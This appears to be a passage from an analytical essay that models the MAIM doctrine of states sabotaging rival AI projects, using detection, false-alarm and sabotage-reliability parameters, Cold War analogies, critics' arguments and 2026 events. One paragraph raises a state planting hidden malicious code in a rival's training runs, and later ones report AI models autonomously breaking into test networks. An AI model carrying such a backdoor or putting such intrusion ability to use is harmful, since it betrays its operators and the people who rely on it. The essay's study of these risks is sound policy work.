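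The American officers had better evidence than Petrov. Suppose an official thinks an attack is 1 percent likely, and a sensor gives an alarm in 90 percent of real attacks and 10 percent of the time when there is no attack. One alarm raises the estimate to 8 percent. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality detects nothing, the estimate drops back to 1 percent, and if it also gives an alarm, the estimate rises to 45 percent. But if both sensors share a fault, a second alarm adds nothing. The matching alarms on screens in Colorado, Washington and Nebraska added nothing for this reason, because all the screens relied on the same computer at NORAD. The five launches reported to Petrov also came from one satellite system, and he had to judge mostly by whether the alarm resembled a plausible attack.

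A government that received several reports of a secret AI project would have to ask whether they all came from the same source. An informant's tip, an intercepted message and an allied agency's warning could all go back to one boastful engineer. Electricity records or a visit to the site would be much better evidence, because they would not depend on the engineer's claims.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders had little time to judge a missile warning. A missile fired from one country's territory would have reached the other in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine sooner. But both countries also had missile submarines at sea, so a leader who waited and turned out to be wrong could still have retaliated. A government that suspects a rival of secretly racing to build AI might have months to decide, which could be time enough for an inspection. If it waits and is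 wrong, however, it may have no effective response left. Its doubts may also persist, because a month without further news does not show that a rival has stopped racing, while a false missile warning is exposed within about half an hour.

These episodes are also weak evidence of how safe the warning systems were, since nobody would be studying them calmly if either had started a war. Even if each alarm had a 30 percent chance of starting one, both would have ended peacefully about half the time. The Soviet authorities kept Petrov's alarm secret until the 1990s, and other alarms may still be secret. Petrov's alarm may also have been less dangerous than the story suggests, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation.

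The record of wars over suspected weapons programs includes mistakes. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, which had no active nuclear program, even though the American government had months to decide and international inspectors were in the country before the invasion.

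## What the models say about the dispute over MAIM

Critics of MAIM expect governments to make mistakes like the one over Iraq, and to threaten attacks that they could not or would not carry out. Proponents answer that any race for superintelligence would bring the same dangers. Much of the dispute is about the size of quantities in the models: the detection probability *d*, the false-alarm probability *f*, the response window *w*, the consequences of a strike, and the reliability of sabotage, σ, which is the chance that an attempt to disable a project succeeds. Most of the calculations so far assumed that every strike works. Both sides argue mainly in words, so putting their points in these terms goes beyond what they wrote, and the worked numbers are illustrations.

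### Watching a rival

Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect poor evidence. Outsiders have trouble seeing clever algorithms like DeepSeek's or more efficient use of training data, which lowers *d*. A state that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. A sudden breakthrough would shorten *w*. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, which is a lot for any spy agency to follow.

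Watching more labs also raises *f*. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance each year of noticing that a given lab is racing, and a 2 percent chance of wrongly accusing one that isn't. With Gan's payoffs, the best truce in the repeated game is worth 2.48 if the government watches one lab. If it watches twelve, it gets at least one false alarm in 22 percent of peaceful years, and the value of the best truce falls to 2.18.

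Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the development of superintelligence itself, with or without MAIM. Debs and Monteiro's model, in which poor detection leads to preventive wars even though no state announces a doctrine, supports them. But this doesn't show that a doctrine of sabotage would help. It would help only if it widened the gap between *d* and *f*, or persuaded two states that were about to race to hold back.

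Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could lead to inspections, because a state under threat might accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because the threat can secure inspections only if it already works, and it can't work if nobody can observe the red line without inspections. How serious this problem is depends on how good intelligence is before inspections begin. With the single-encounter numbers (G = 10 for an unanswered race, L = 20 for the damage from a strike, *f* = 0.1), a deterrer needs a *d* of only 0.4, so fairly poor intelligence would be enough. If *d* is below that, MIRI sees little alternative to threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI. Raising L to 50 would lower the required *d* to 0.25, but MIRI notes that such threats seem unprecedented and that states have good reason to resist blackmail.

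### Red lines and small steps

The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to draw is an intelligence recursion. In most projections, this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, but David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. MIRI adds that a state that waits for a recursion to begin is reacting as late as it can. In Gan's model, two states can afford enough monitoring only if the window is longer than about seven months. If that figure carried over, a ten-month recursion would leave room for deterrence but a four-month one would not, so "months" is too vague an answer to Abecassis.

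MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. That would lengthen *w*. It would also lower *f*, because building the data center would itself break the rule, and a rival wouldn't have to guess what the building was for. But both states would give up some benefits of AI. If a late red line allows *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3, the best repeated truce is worth 1.80. If an earlier one allows *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 but lowers the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.3, the truce is worth 2.17. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines, and argue that the transparency MAIM encourages would help enforce them.

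In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also object that a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. Delaney gives a similar example in a later essay: Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none of them would shoot.

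A calculation suggests that small steps reduce the deterrer's willingness to strike more than they weaken the threat of a strike. Suppose the rival advances in ten steps, each worth a tenth of the prize. The threat of a full strike would deter a single step even if an alarm sounded only about 14 percent of the time after a step, compared with 10 percent when there was none. But stopping one step also gives the deterrer only a tenth of the benefit. If it would strike at a whole race when it was at least 50 percent sure, it would have to be 91 percent sure to strike at one step. Weak evidence can't make it that sure, and the rival knows this, so it takes the step.

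An escalation ladder partly solves this problem. If the deterrer answers each step with sabotage that does a tenth of the damage, and loses a tenth as much when the sabotage is a mistake, it again needs to be only 50 percent sure. But the milder sabotage deters a step only if *d* for that step is at least 0.4, the same threshold as for the whole race. The ladder therefore works against gradual progress if each small step is about as visible as a full race would be, which seems unlikely without inspections.

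### Sabotage that may fail

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI doubts that subtler attacks would achieve much more. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides advanced more slowly, but sabotage did not stop AI development in any of the exercises. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

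Adding σ to the single-encounter model is simple. If a failed strike does no damage and leaves the racer with its full gain, a state that strikes after every alarm deters racing when

σ ≥ G / [dG + (d − f)L]

With G = 10, L = 20, *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, sabotage has to succeed at least 62.5 percent of the time. A deterrer with perfectly reliable weapons would have to answer the same share of alarms, because a failed attack has the same effect on the rival's calculation as no attack. The table shows how better intelligence or a heavier strike could make up for unreliable sabotage.

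| Reliability of sabotage (σ) | Detection needed if L = 20 and *f* = 0.1 | Damage needed if *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 13 |
| 0.625 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 38 |
| 0.25 | Impossible | 68 |

Once σ falls below about 0.36, even certain detection isn't enough at L = 20. Several small weaknesses can also combine to undermine deterrence. Suppose the deterrer answers 85 percent of alarms, 85 percent of its attacks work and the rival recognizes 85 percent of those as sabotage. Then only 61 percent of alarms lead to a successful attack that the rival sees as a consequence of racing, just short of the 62.5 percent required.

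The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a more radical objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its AI development loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage, namely the program. If so, L is zero, because a racer that gets caught is no worse off than a state that never tried. The formula then reduces to σd ≥ 1, so the rival would have to be certain of both detecting the project and defeating it.

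Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if no attack ever came, and could expect any attacks to become more severe. If that protection cost the racer 4, the threat would work once σd reached 0.6, even with L at zero. L is also unlikely to be zero if restraint still allows ordinary AI, because a state whose data centers run its banks and hospitals has more to lose from a strike than one that has already given up most advanced AI. MIRI's early red lines would therefore make racing easier to see but leave a racer with less to lose.

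Some kinds of sabotage don't require destroying anything. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that stealing a rival's model is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft lowers the racer's gain, G, and can work even against a project that is too well protected to disable. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models with military tasks. A false claim would have this effect only if American engineers couldn't rule it out.

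### Who would actually strike?

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney infer that a Chinese cyberattack on American AI could carry a risk of nuclear war, and that China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination instead. In the inspection game, that would make B, the deterrer's benefit from a justified strike, negative, so the deterrer would never strike, however good its evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, and that mutual assured destruction would also have seemed absurd in 1930. They add that agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks without needing much justification. That makes threats on the lower rungs of the ladder believable, but it is little evidence that a threat to use missiles would be.

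Unreliable weapons also make a threat less credible. If a strike works only 70 percent of the time, and a wrongful strike does the deterrer the same harm, K, whether or not it works, B falls by 30 percent while K stays the same. With the earlier numbers, the rival races 19 percent of the time instead of 14, and the deterrer has to answer 89 percent of alarms instead of 62.5.

Delaney lists one measure that would make strikes easier to carry out: building data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military sites. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. If this halved K, racing would fall from 14 percent to about 8 percent, as in the inspection game, but the share of the deterrer's strikes that hit a state that wasn't racing would rise from half to two thirds. Strikes would also become rarer, so an innocent state would still be struck about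 as often as before.

### How long it could last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence might slow AI for a while but could not halt it permanently. Better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites would eventually remove the need for huge data centers, which are the easiest targets. Well-funded projects could also use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in the projects' security. In the models, these changes would lower both σ and *d* over time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

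A temporary deterrent can still work if nobody knows when it will end. With *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, the repeated truce worked if the rivalry was expected to last at least about two years. That minimum is optimistic here, because a state that had raced in secret would be ahead when deterrence ended.

Mazarr expects a gentler transition, in which superintelligence emerges unevenly from many small steps and no single moment gives one side total control. He would replace MAIM with a Resilient Equilibrium, in which the two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI development and make their societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller also prefer resilience to threats of sabotage.

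Resilience can weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on who has it. A racer that hides and disperses its data centers lowers both σ and *d*. A state that could withstand whatever a superintelligent rival did to it would reduce G, the rival's gain from racing. If G fell from 10 to 5, sabotage would have to work only 38 percent of the time to deter the rival. Resilience therefore strengthens deterrence if it reduces G faster than it reduces the reliability of sabotage.

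### What changed by late 2026

Critics and proponents made most of these arguments in 2025. The leading labs now have models stronger than any they have released, and AI systems do a growing share of the labs' research. A foreign government can test a released model, but it needs spies to learn about an unreleased one. Unreleased models therefore lower *d* and leave less of *w* once a government finds out about them. Their effect on *f* is uncertain, because a government might assume the worst about a lab that releases little, or might learn to ignore the lack of releases.

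Automated research shortens *w* further, since a state can gain ground faster once its AI systems do the work. It also raises *f* if the red line is a recursion, because everyday research at every lab looks more and more like the forbidden activity. *d* could rise or fall. An automated lab needs fewer people, so there are fewer potential informants, but it also needs a lot of computing power, which uses visible amounts of electricity. The effect on σ is also unclear. An attack on the data center would stop the automated researchers along with the training run, but those researchers might also help repair the damage or move the work elsewhere.

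The most concrete new evidence concerns hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through its hardest network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Until April 2026, no model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute had reviewed the harder network's design for security and hadn't planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing.

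These results bear more directly on *d* than on σ because the test measured breaking in. A spy mainly has to get in and read what is there, whereas a saboteur also has to cause damage that lasts after the victim notices it. The test left out the security staff who would watch a real lab's network and the safeguards on a publicly available model, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A spy who wanted to stay inside a lab for months would have to avoid those staff. Still, *d* will probably rise unless defenders improve just as fast.

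The direction of the effect on σ is unknown. The same models can search a lab's own systems for weaknesses, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expected, and the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who uses them first and best. The effect on *f* is also unclear, because stolen documents could help a government check an alarm, but a rival that expected theft could plant false documents. Speed helps the deterrer in one respect, because preparing an attack in days instead of months would leave more of the response window for checking whether the alarm is true.

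When hacking is cheap, more states could also use it. In tests covering models up to February 2026, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the frontier in hacking than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the frontier's more recent jumps. If they do, more governments will be able to watch and sabotage a rival's labs. Victims will then have more suspects, and more governments might misjudge a state that holds back.

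The results also weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions by hardening its projects and refusing transparency despite mild sabotage. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, and peaceful labs will follow such advice too. If 90 percent of racing states and 60 percent of peaceful ones hardened their labs, seeing a rival do so would raise the estimated probability that it is racing from 14 percent to only about 20 percent. Refusing inspections would be better evidence, because a lab can protect itself against thieves and still let agreed inspectors in.

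Diplomacy has also advanced, though not as far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" in the American name refers to AI in general, since President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it an AI dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

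Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the channel was still under development in mid-November, and the governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. None of this lets either side inspect the other's labs, so *d* hardly changes. Explaining an accident quickly might keep a rival from mistaking it for an attack, and using the channel to ask about a suspicious project might lower *f*.

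| Development | *d* | *f* | *w* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models kept inside labs | Down | Unknown | Down | Little direct effect |
| AI doing more of the research | Unknown | Up | Down | Unknown |
| AI that can break into hardened networks | Probably up | Unknown | More of it usable | Unknown |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Little direct effect | Down, if used to check alarms | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |

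### What agreed rules would change

If the two governments agreed on red lines, neither would have to guess what the other considered racing. Commercial projects would set off fewer alarms, so *f* would fall. Drawing the lines early would also lengthen *w*, but it would rule out some useful AI. An agreement could also move the two governments out of mutual racing, which remains an equilibrium even with good detection.

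Inspections would raise *d* and lower *f* at the same time, which changing the standard of evidence cannot do. They would also make unreliable sabotage less of a problem. If inspectors raised *d* from 0.6 to 0.8 and cut *f* from 0.1 to 0.02, the σ needed to deter racing would fall from 62.5 percent to about 42 percent. What inspectors learned about a site might also raise σ, but that would bring the first-strike danger described earlier.

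A hotline would lower *f* only if the accused backed up its denial with evidence the accuser could check, such as purchase records or a visit. If *f* is 0.3 and such exchanges resolve half of all false alarms without clearing anyone who was racing, the best repeated truce would be worth 2.27 instead of 1.80.

Each of these checks takes time, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that *w* is getting shorter. If it shrinks to a few weeks, governments won't have time to negotiate access to a suspect site after an alarm. Inspectors would have to be there already, or the chips would have to continuously report what they were computing.
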